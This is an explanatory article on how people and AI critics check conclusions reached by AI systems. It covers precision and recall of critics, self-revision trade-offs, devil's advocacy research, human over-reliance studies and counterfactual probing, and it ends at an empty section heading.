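# Human adversarial review and AI critics for checking conclusions reached by AI systems

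## What it means to challenge an AI's conclusion

AI systems now produce finished work such as diagnoses, mathematical proofs, changes to programs and research findings. Challenging such a conclusion means looking for reasons it is wrong before anyone accepts it or acts on it. The challenger can be a person or a critic, which is an AI model asked or trained to say what is wrong with a conclusion. In adversarial review, the reviewer's whole task is to find reasons the conclusion is wrong, whereas an ordinary reviewer would give a balanced opinion. Journals and auditors have long done something similar with human work. Much of the recent evidence on AI critics comes from their reviews of papers that people wrote, so it matters in each case whose work the critic was checking.

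### The four steps

In every method, a system first proposes a conclusion and a reviewer objects to it. The system or someone else then responds to the objection. The last step is to reach a final answer from the conclusion and the criticism, under a rule that may have the system revise its conclusion, a judge decide, or a panel vote.

In an early example from OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to answer questions, criticise answers and revise them, as described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. One question asks for the setting of a short story. The first answer is a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer names Minecraft. Because reviewers also make mistakes, there is a yes-or-no judgement before the revision on whether the critique is valid and helpful.

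A challenge can fail at any step. The reviewer can miss the error or object to something correct, the response can replace one wrong answer with another, and the rule for settling the dispute can reject a sound conclusion. Final accuracy alone doesn't show which of these failures occurred, so researchers count them separately.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of a reviewer's objections that point to real errors, and the remaining objections are false alarms. A reviewer can score perfectly on one measure and still be of little or no use, either by objecting to everything (perfect recall) or by objecting only once, to an obvious error (perfect precision).

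If 100 of an AI system's 1,000 conclusions are wrong, a critic that finds 70% of the errors and also objects to 10% of the sound conclusions will raise 70 correct objections and 90 false alarms. Only 44% of its objections are right. The critic passes the other 840 conclusions, of which 30 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% before review to 3.6% among the conclusions that pass.

The critic does useful work here, and yet most of its objections are mistaken. The reason is the base rate, the share of conclusions that were wrong to begin with. Sound conclusions outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more objections than the real errors do. The same critic looks very different when the base rate changes:

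| Wrong conclusions per 1,000 | Errors found | False alarms | Share of objections that are right | Share of passing conclusions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 210 | 70 | 75% | 12.5% |

As AI systems become more accurate, the same critic's objections become less likely to be right. In the top row, a person would have to check about fourteen false alarms for every real error the critic caught. Cutting false alarms helps a great deal. If the critic objected to 2% of sound conclusions instead of 10%, its precision in the middle row would rise from 44% to about 80%, even with the same recall.

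### From finding an error to correcting it

So far the critic has only held conclusions back. Suppose instead that every objection changes the answer, making wrong answers right and right answers wrong. The critic then corrects 70 of the 100 wrong conclusions but spoils 90 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy drops from 90% to 88% even though the critic finds most of the errors.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, puts this trade-off in a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers, *R* the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision repairs) and *H* the harm rate (the share of right answers that revision spoils). Then

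change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*.

Revision raises accuracy only if *R*/*H* is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*), where *A* is the share of the system's initial answers that are right, *R* is the chance that revision corrects a wrong answer, and *H* is the chance that it makes a right answer wrong. For a system that is right 90% of the time, *R* must be more than nine times *H*. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times *H*.

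Two of Zhang's test runs show the effect. In both, a model revised its own answers without outside help and corrected 35% of its wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B, working on school maths problems, also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points, because it had started at 17% and had few right answers to lose. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no reading questions, changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by about one point because it had started at 89% and had few wrong answers to correct.

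A critic can sense that an answer is flawed without being able to say where, but a person who has to act on the objection needs to know what the error is. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a worked solution was correct and, if it was flawed, to name the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging correctness but clearly worse at naming the error.

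A reviewer who correctly identifies a fault must still work out whether it changes the conclusion. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen frontier models and a computer simulator that recommended one of four designs for a system serving language models. The researchers had altered one calculation in the simulator, which made the recommendation wrong on half of the problems. On the other half, the alteration changed the predicted numbers but not which design was best. About a quarter of the responses that identified the faulty calculation still chose the wrong design. Some kept a bad recommendation, and others rejected a good one because of the fault. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the thirteen, named the fault in every response but still rejected a good recommendation seven times in 87.

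Adversarial review invites critics to treat a valid objection as proof that a conclusion is wrong, but the conclusion can still be right. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted errors in the working of DeepSeek's R1 models on school maths problems, the models reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the error stayed in the visible working. A critic who rejected those answers because of the planted error would be wrong, even though the objection to the step was correct.

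Knowing that an answer is wrong is also different from producing a better one. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, distinguishes between a model failing to think of an alternative and thinking of it but not adopting it.

### Where the test errors come from

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which conclusions are wrong. Researchers learn this in three ways, each of which limits what the rates mean.

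Naturally occurring errors are mistakes that a system or a human author made and that nobody planted. They are the errors a reviewer will meet in use, and the best guide to how many false alarms it will raise. But nobody has a full list of them. In arithmetic, a known final answer shows that a solution is wrong, but not which step failed. A research paper usually has no answer key, and without one nobody can calculate recall, the share of all errors that the reviewer finds.

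One way to test a reviewer is to plant a known mistake in a text and check whether the reviewer finds it. Researchers turned to planted errors because natural ones make noisy data and are hard to gather in quantity, according to *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark made by altering passages of scientific papers to break a claim the paper makes. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in human-written papers in eight subject areas, and the strongest AI reviewer caught 71.6% of them.

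That figure measures recall, not precision. When the reviewer objects to a passage without a planted error, the objection may be a false alarm or may identify a real mistake by the paper's authors, and the list of planted errors can't be used to determine which. Nguyen and colleagues learned about precision by putting one of the systems online, where its users complained mostly about false positives and minor nitpicks.

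Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, used a language model to write contradictions into papers and had human raters assess 50 of the contradictions. The raters judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A reviewer could catch some of the ill-fitting ones just by noticing the awkward join, so recall on planted errors is probably an optimistic estimate of recall on real ones.

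Expert-marked errors come from specialists who read a solution and record what is wrong with it and where. FindTheFlaws is a group of five such datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, Lojban (a constructed language) and some law. In one medical set, the flaws are mistakes that models made on questions chosen to be hard for them, while experts wrote the flawed science solutions on purpose. The sets also contain correct solutions, so researchers can use them to measure a critic's false alarms as well as its recall. They can also check whether the critic found the actual fault or only guessed that there was one.

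These sets are limited by their reliance on experts. Expert marking is slow and costly, and the law set has only 40 solutions. Specialists also disagree. In the medical set, a single clinician named the recorded error in 34% of flawed solutions, against 80% for the best model. In a programming task built on arguments that reached the right verdict on a piece of code for faulty reasons, the expert baseline matched the recorded fault 26% of the time and the best model 40%. Scores that low reflect the quality of the answer key as much as the critic's ability. Recchia and colleagues also used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions of an error matched, which may favour some styles of explanation.

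Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that the score of a tool for detecting unsupported statements in AI text depends on both the tool and the benchmark, so two scores are comparable only when the benchmarks are sufficiently alike. The same applies to critics. If one critic has a recall of 70% on one test and another has a recall of 50% on a different test, we can't tell from those figures which critic is better.

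### Why a separate challenger

Developers train models on people's judgements of their outputs, and people who cannot check an output properly may reward one that only looks good. To address this, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a critic to point out what the rater would miss. In their 2022 study, they asked raters to list the faults in short summaries, some written by a model and some by people, and showed half of the raters up to eight model-written critiques. Unaided raters found a fault in 54% of the model's summaries, while those shown critiques found one in 78%.

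Some of the human-written summaries were deliberately misleading, each with a planted flaw. Aided raters found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided raters, so recall rose. Precision barely changed, with 71% of criticisms valid with help and 73% without. The models were small by present standards and the task was simple, so the numbers are out of date. Planting flaws and counting valid objections separately is still the right design.

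A model that can criticise a summary may still fail to correct its own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again. On a sample of school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

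Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the experimenters' use of the true answer to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% with that help, but the models could not judge for themselves which answers to leave alone. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another, producing nine responses in total, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

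Whether a model corrects a mistake depends partly on whose words it thinks it is checking. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake in either a user's message or the model's own half-finished answer. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning recovered from the mistake 64.5% less often, on average, when it appeared as their own. This is a strong argument for a separate reviewer, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) builds on it by moving the review to a fresh session, where the text is presented as someone else's.

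When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as another's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of the rest were probably beyond the models' knowledge. Using a second copy of the same model as the reviewer means that no copy has to judge its own work, but the second copy still lacks whatever competence the first one lacked.

Self-review works better in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them, and attributed this to training material full of false starts and corrections. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five more recent models and found that self-review now raises accuracy overall. The gain is largest where an answer is easy to check. On logic puzzles in which a model can test its solution against the stated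 conditions, review removed about two thirds of the errors and spoiled at most 2.1% of answers. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%, so its accuracy barely rose.

The newest models do better still, though results vary between them. Hwang and colleagues asked each model to review its first choice of design. Across all thirteen models, the review corrected 179 choices and made 50 correct ones wrong. GPT-6 Astra corrected 14 and made one wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong. Self-revision is still unreliable in smaller and older open models, where it lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 pairings of model and task that Zhang examined.

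The blanket finding of 2023 is therefore out of date for the best systems, though the risk of talking a model out of a right answer is smaller but remains. It is less clear whether a separate challenger still beats self-review in the strongest models. The review turn in SIRIS also let models open files they had skipped the first time, and Hwang and colleagues did not compare it with an independent second attempt that used the same amount of compute.

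## People who argue against the conclusion

Institutions have long appointed people to argue against a decision before making it. From 1587 the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional office in 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), but when it considered Mother Teresa it invited the essayist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

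Psychologists have tested whether it matters if critics believe their own objections, as Hitchens did, or argue against a candidate because the job requires it, as a devil's advocate does. Their results are relevant to any plan to tell a reviewer to attack an AI's conclusion.

### How a review is set up

Few organisations can have a person check every conclusion, so someone has to decide which ones a person will see. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this choice with 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A rule then accepted the answer or passed it to a human reviewer.

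GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to show with statistical confidence that each model and its reviewers together met a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An AI system's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human checking it will need, because that also depends on whether anyone can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

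The next choice is what to show the reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the answer has to redo the work. Adding the AI's explanation lets the reviewer follow the argument, but the explanation may be persuasive even when it is wrong. If the AI links each step to a passage or a calculation, the reviewer can check the answer against its sources.

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's cannot copy it, and any disagreement between the two shows where to look. However, the reviewer has to do the whole task again. Starting from the AI's answer is quicker, but the first judgement people see can anchor the ones they make afterwards.

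Finally, the organiser has to say what the reviewer's job is and who rules on the objections. A reviewer whose only task is to find faults may produce some even when the conclusion is sound, which is a good reason to have someone else rule on the objections. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, similarly argue that a reviewer who criticises a research paper should not alone turn that criticism into a recommendation to accept or reject it. They propose that someone else first check whether the evidence supports the criticism, and that the paper's authors be able to contest it. This proposal is untested, and a second check takes time.

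### Considering the opposite

The mildest form of adversarial review is to have people argue against themselves. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried this in two experiments, reported in *Considering the opposite*. In the first, people with firm views on the death penalty read studies for and against the claim that it deters crime. Such people tend to accept the studies they agree with and criticize the others. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

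The second experiment dealt with first impressions. People who want to find out whether a stranger is an extravert, for example, tend to ask questions that an extravert would answer with a yes. Lord and colleagues used materials that brought the opposite possibility to mind. Across the two experiments, which had 150 participants, they found that considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

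The finding is useful for writing instructions to reviewers. Most people think they are already objective, so asking them to imagine the opposite result gives them something more concrete to do than telling them to "be objective". But the experiments measured bias in judging social research and strangers' personalities, not how many errors people find in a proof or a diagnosis.

### Appointed and sincere dissent

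A devil's advocate is a second person who argues against a conclusion. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) of the technique. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), its main result was that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

Researchers usually compare devil's advocacy with an "expert" approach, in which a group receives a recommendation and nobody argues against it. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that past research found devil's advocacy better than the expert approach. That research also favoured dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must propose a rival plan as well as attack the first one.

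Intelligence agencies use devil's advocates too. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on twelve techniques for intelligence analysts and found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy works. The review also suggested that weighing the evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, so a reviewer who collects objections without judging how much each one counts may be skipping the more valuable step.

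An appointed objector, then, seems better than none. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether one is as good as a person who sincerely disagrees. In their first experiment, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated by computer. Each group had to agree on compensation for an injured person, choosing from eight ranges, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. The researchers had picked a case in which participants would favour a low sum.

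Participants read scripted messages. In some groups, everyone appeared to agree. In others, one member argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the results had to come from what participants believed about the person making them.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter came up with the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. A devil's advocate is meant to make people question their views, but the participants who had faced one thought of more reasons why they had been right.

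One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with a management problem that groups discussed for eight rounds. In groups with a devil's advocate, participants either didn't know the advocate's own opinion, knew that the advocate privately agreed with them, or knew that the advocate believed the argument. A sincere dissenter, again using the same script, led participants to propose more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, even when participants knew that the advocate believed the argument.

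Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage with a role-player as they would with an opponent. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she said that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Her explanation is plausible, but the experiments show only that assigning the role made a difference, not why.

Outside the laboratory, an appointed objector also has to work without a script. People struggle to argue points they do not believe and may raise superficial objections, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), which gives the dissenting role to an AI agent instead.

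### Whether dissent leads to right answers

People can produce more thoughts and more creative solutions without making fewer mistakes. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) provide better evidence about mistakes in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In 19 groups, every member had all the information, and all 19 chose correctly. In the other 116, the researchers divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew.

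The researchers also controlled which candidates the members favoured before they met:

| Opinions before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and at least one was right | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available information, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54%. Members of one group that agreed exchanged no information and just stated their preferences and chose the candidate they all liked.

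A mistaken reviewer can therefore be useful by making others go back to the evidence. But the gain from disagreement among people who were all wrong barely reached statistical significance, and about three quarters of those groups still chose badly. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, in 1985, found no gain. In that experiment, 12% of groups with conflicting opinions chose correctly, compared with 24% of groups that agreed. Having someone in the group who knew the right answer made a much bigger difference than disagreement alone.

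Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), a study of 201 employees and managers, found that real differences of opinion did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate did. But De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

Schwenk's result and Nemeth's are compatible, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no opposition and Nemeth compared them with sincere opposition. For reviews of AI work, the results suggest asking several people for their own answers and letting anyone who disagrees with the AI argue for their own view. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that formally appointing that person as devil's advocate could even lose the benefit of their disagreement. However, none of these experiments involved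 an AI's conclusion, and none measured recall or false alarms, so a devil's advocate who fails to stimulate anyone's thinking might still spot an error such as a wrong sign in an equation.

### When people trust the AI too much

People who check an AI's answer often accept it too readily, which researchers call over-reliance. It does the most damage when someone accepts a wrong answer on a question they would have got right alone. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is to ignore good advice because it comes from a machine.

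*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

The results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means that the combination did better:

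| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |
| Against the better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Against the better of the two, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |

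People did better with AI help than without it, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better still working alone. For creative tasks, the gain from combining them is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most checking is more like a decision task, because the reviewer chooses between accepting and rejecting.

The most important factor was whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems that were right 73% of the time. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. When it was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

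The recovery and harm rates that Zhang used for self-revision can also be applied to the changes these people made to the AI's answers. In the bird task, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and human involvement raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers, or 63%. In the hotel task, they made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, which lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

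Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits their results, and it is a problem for human review of the strongest systems. As an AI outperforms its reviewers on more tasks, more reviews will fall into the group where combining people with AI reduced accuracy.

Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's explanation and showing them its confidence, made no significant difference on average. A more promising idea is to divide the work so that the AI does only the parts at which it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments tried this with a division fixed in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Teams of people and trained critics, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, divide the work in a related way.

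The experiments also ended before most of today's AI systems existed, and their participants generally had to make a decision, not find out what was wrong with the AI's answer. The averages may therefore not hold for present systems or for adversarial review. But the losses occurred because people could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject, and people still have that problem.

### Checking an AI's reading of court papers

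A more recent experiment, on default judgments, had a better outcome. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. It still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, but staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend only about four minutes on each debt-collection case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, the claim had a defect so serious that the court should have refused. Another 10% called for a smaller award, and 32% had errors the creditor should have corrected first.

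The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that reads the human-written papers in a case and assesses whether each of seven requirements is met. It also highlights the quotations and tables it relied on in the original document. The user is therefore checking an AI's conclusion with the evidence for it in view.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They did half of the reviews with the assistant and half without, which gave 204 pairs of reviews drawn from a pool of 168 cases. On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by 25.9%.

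| Requirement | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
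| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Errors fell by 47% to 62% on the first three requirements, and the changes on the other four were too small to rule out chance. The time savings were statistically significant, at 24% to 34%, for every requirement except the chain of ownership and the proof of agreement.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a claim over the date of last payment, they were right 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% with it. Recall on that requirement rose only from 91% to 97%. Recall improved most for requests for more money than the complaint allowed. Unaided students caught 61% of these and aided students caught 94%, but there were only 18 to find.

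The AI was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. Students with AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, whereas the older experiments suggested that adding a person would make the results worse. Worledge and colleagues did not find the students' advantage over the AI alone statistically significant.

The quotations may explain the difference, because checking a highlighted date takes seconds and is faster than finding it in about 55 pages of documents. That explanation fits the results by requirement, since some of the smallest time savings came where the work needed more reasoning or very little searching. Worledge and colleagues also note that earlier research found more over-reliance when people saw free-form explanations, and less when they could check an answer against evidence. But every student with the assistant saw the quotations,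 so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the recommendations.

Students still relied too much on the assistant at times. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The experiment's rules may also have favoured the assistant a little, because any requirement that a student did not reach within ten minutes counted as satisfied, so a slow reader could miss a defect without having looked for it.

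On the other hand, the unaided students were probably a tougher comparison than real court staff, since they had a checklist and more than twice the time. The court had rejected none of the requests in one sample, even though six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment. But court staff have more experience, so a trial at the court could go either way. The experiment is good evidence that people can check AI work well when each claim comes with its source. It does not test whether telling them to attack the AI's answer would help further.

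### Outside experts and AI research

Court papers at least contain the facts the reviewer needs. Research findings are harder to check, because a finding can rest on data, earlier papers and an interpretation of both. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a research goal and a dataset, and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading the literature. It then writes a report that cites code or a paper for its statements.

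For *Kosmos* (November 2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had independent scientists assess 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall, including 85.5% of those based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted results. This last group made up less than a fifth of the statements, so its figure is imprecise, but the gap is large.

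Readers are also most likely to act on the interpretations, which citations do the least to support. A reviewer can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but judging whether the results add up to a discovery requires knowing the field and thinking of other explanations. Adversarial review can help most with these judgments, but the people qualified to make them are also the scarcest.

A report's main conclusion can be much less reliable than its individual statements, because it may depend on several of them at once. If a conclusion needed five statements to be true, and each had an independent 79.4% chance of being accurate, all five would be accurate only about 32% of the time. This is a rough guide, because real errors are unlikely to be independent.

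Reviewers can check mathematics with more certainty, but the amount of AI work can overwhelm them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The withdrawal shows that someone checked those three closely, but not whether that person worked at OpenAI. Three in 722 is not an error rate, since one day is far too short for mathematicians to read the rest.

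A computer can do the most laborious part of the review for many of the manuscripts. About 45% came with code that a proof checker can verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so it would reject a step with the wrong sign. A person then has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one the manuscript claims to prove, which usually takes much less time than checking the proof. People or AI critics have to check the arguments in the remaining manuscripts, roughly 400, line by line.

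## Counterfactual probing

A reviewer who can't check a conclusion directly can still test the system that reached it. A counterfactual probe changes one fact, premise or claim to see whether the system's answer or confidence changes as it should. If an AI concludes that a creditor sued too late because the debtor last paid in 2017, moving that payment to the month before the lawsuit should reverse the conclusion. A system that keeps its answer fails the probe. The reviewer needs to know only how the two answers should differ, not which is right, so a wrong answer can still pass.

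### Altering a statement and comparing confidence

*Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Feng, 2025) uses probes to find hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. The idea is that a model that has learned a fact will rate close variants of it as unlikely to be true, while a model that hasn't will rate the variants about as likely as the original.

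The method first splits a model's output into separate statements. It then generates altered versions of each statement, of four kinds:

- **Entity:** Newton, instead of Einstein, developed the theory of relativity.
- **Date:** the Second World War ended in 1944 instead of 1945.
- **Quantity:** the human heart has three chambers instead of four.
- **Logic:** wet streets cause rain, instead of the reverse.

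Next, the model gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, in the original statement and in each altered one. The sensitivity of a statement *s* is the average gap between its confidence and that of its altered versions *c*:

Sensitivity(*s*) = mean of |Conf(*s*) − Conf(*c*)|.

Here are two invented examples with four altered versions each, the number Feng used:

| Confidence in the statement | Confidence in the altered versions | Gaps | Sensitivity |
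|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.55 | 0.1, 0.05, 0, 0.15 | 0.075 |

In the second row, the model has nearly the same confidence in the statement as in its variants, so the method flags the statement. The decision also uses the variance of the confidence scores, but Feng describes the weighting of the two measures only as "learned or heuristic".

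The method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.816 on 100 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Self-consistency, which measures how well repeated answers to the same question agree, scored 0.786. Probing took 3.2 seconds per statement, so checking 100 statements one at a time would take more than five minutes.

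Counterfactual probing's lead over self-consistency is small. Both had 80% recall, and precision was 83% for probing and 77% for self-consistency. If half of the 100 answers were false, as Feng's description of a balanced set suggests, probing raised about eight false alarms and self-consistency about twelve. Feng also tuned the thresholds on TruthfulQA, which may have favoured probing there. The other two datasets hold 200 factual statements and 50 known hallucinations. The hallucination set has no true statements, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

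More seriously, Feng's examples contradict the method. Low sensitivity is meant to be the warning sign, but the four flagged statements have sensitivities of 0.64 to 0.72, close to the 0.75 of the safe statement in the table above. Feng writes that the method flagged a claim about the length of the Nile for its "minimal sensitivity", yet lists its sensitivity as 0.72, the highest of the four.

The formula may be part of the reason, because it ignores the direction of the gap. One of the flagged statements is that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988. A model that gives this statement a confidence of 0.1 and the correct year 0.9 produces a gap of 0.8, and so does a model with those two values reversed. A statement can therefore get a high sensitivity score whether the model rates it as likely true or likely false.

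*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing the confidence in a claim by the total confidence in the claim and its rivals, unless that total is below 1. If the altered versions in the table were all rivals that could not be true together, the first statement would score 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and the second 0.7/3.2 = 0.22. The Berlin Wall claim would keep its low score of 0.1.

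They also explain that rival answers help because a model with little information about a subject tends to rate any claim it is given as likely. If it has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan, it might assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. On 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence across rival answers tended to be higher when the model had answered wrongly. Their full method combines this check with self-consistency. With ten calls to the model, it gave better confidence estimates than self-consistency alone did with 100.

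Neither method catches a false claim that a model confidently rates as true. A model that gives 0.9 to a popular myth and 0.1 to every alternative has a sensitivity of 0.8 and passes. A high score therefore shows only that the model strongly favors the claim, while a low score is a good reason to look the claim up, because the model can't distinguish it from the alternatives.

### Changing a premise

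A reviewer can change something the conclusion depends on instead of asking the system how confident it is. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes the question of whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. The correct answer is yes, but it would be no if sea level were 4,000 metres higher, so a system that still answers yes after that change has made a mistake.

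Counterfactual probing can also work when people disagree about the right answer, as long as they agree on which way a change should move it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real records. They then made ten versions of each suspect with a clearly better or worse criminal record and everything else the same. A worse record should not help a suspect get bail, but in 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail to a suspect and granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

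At least one decision in each of those pairs must be wrong, though the probe can't show which. We learn much less from the other 95% of suspects. A model that denied bail to everyone would pass every time, because its answer would never change in the wrong direction. A question whose answer has to change, like the one about Mount Fuji, would expose such a model. But a model could respond correctly to the change and still be wrong about the original case for some other reason.

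A reviewer can also alter the model's reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) inserts an altered argument and labels which answer each later part of the response supports. If the model's answer does not reflect the inserted argument, the visible reasoning may not determine the answer. The answer could still be right, as it often was when researchers planted errors in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models.

### Pushing back on a right answer

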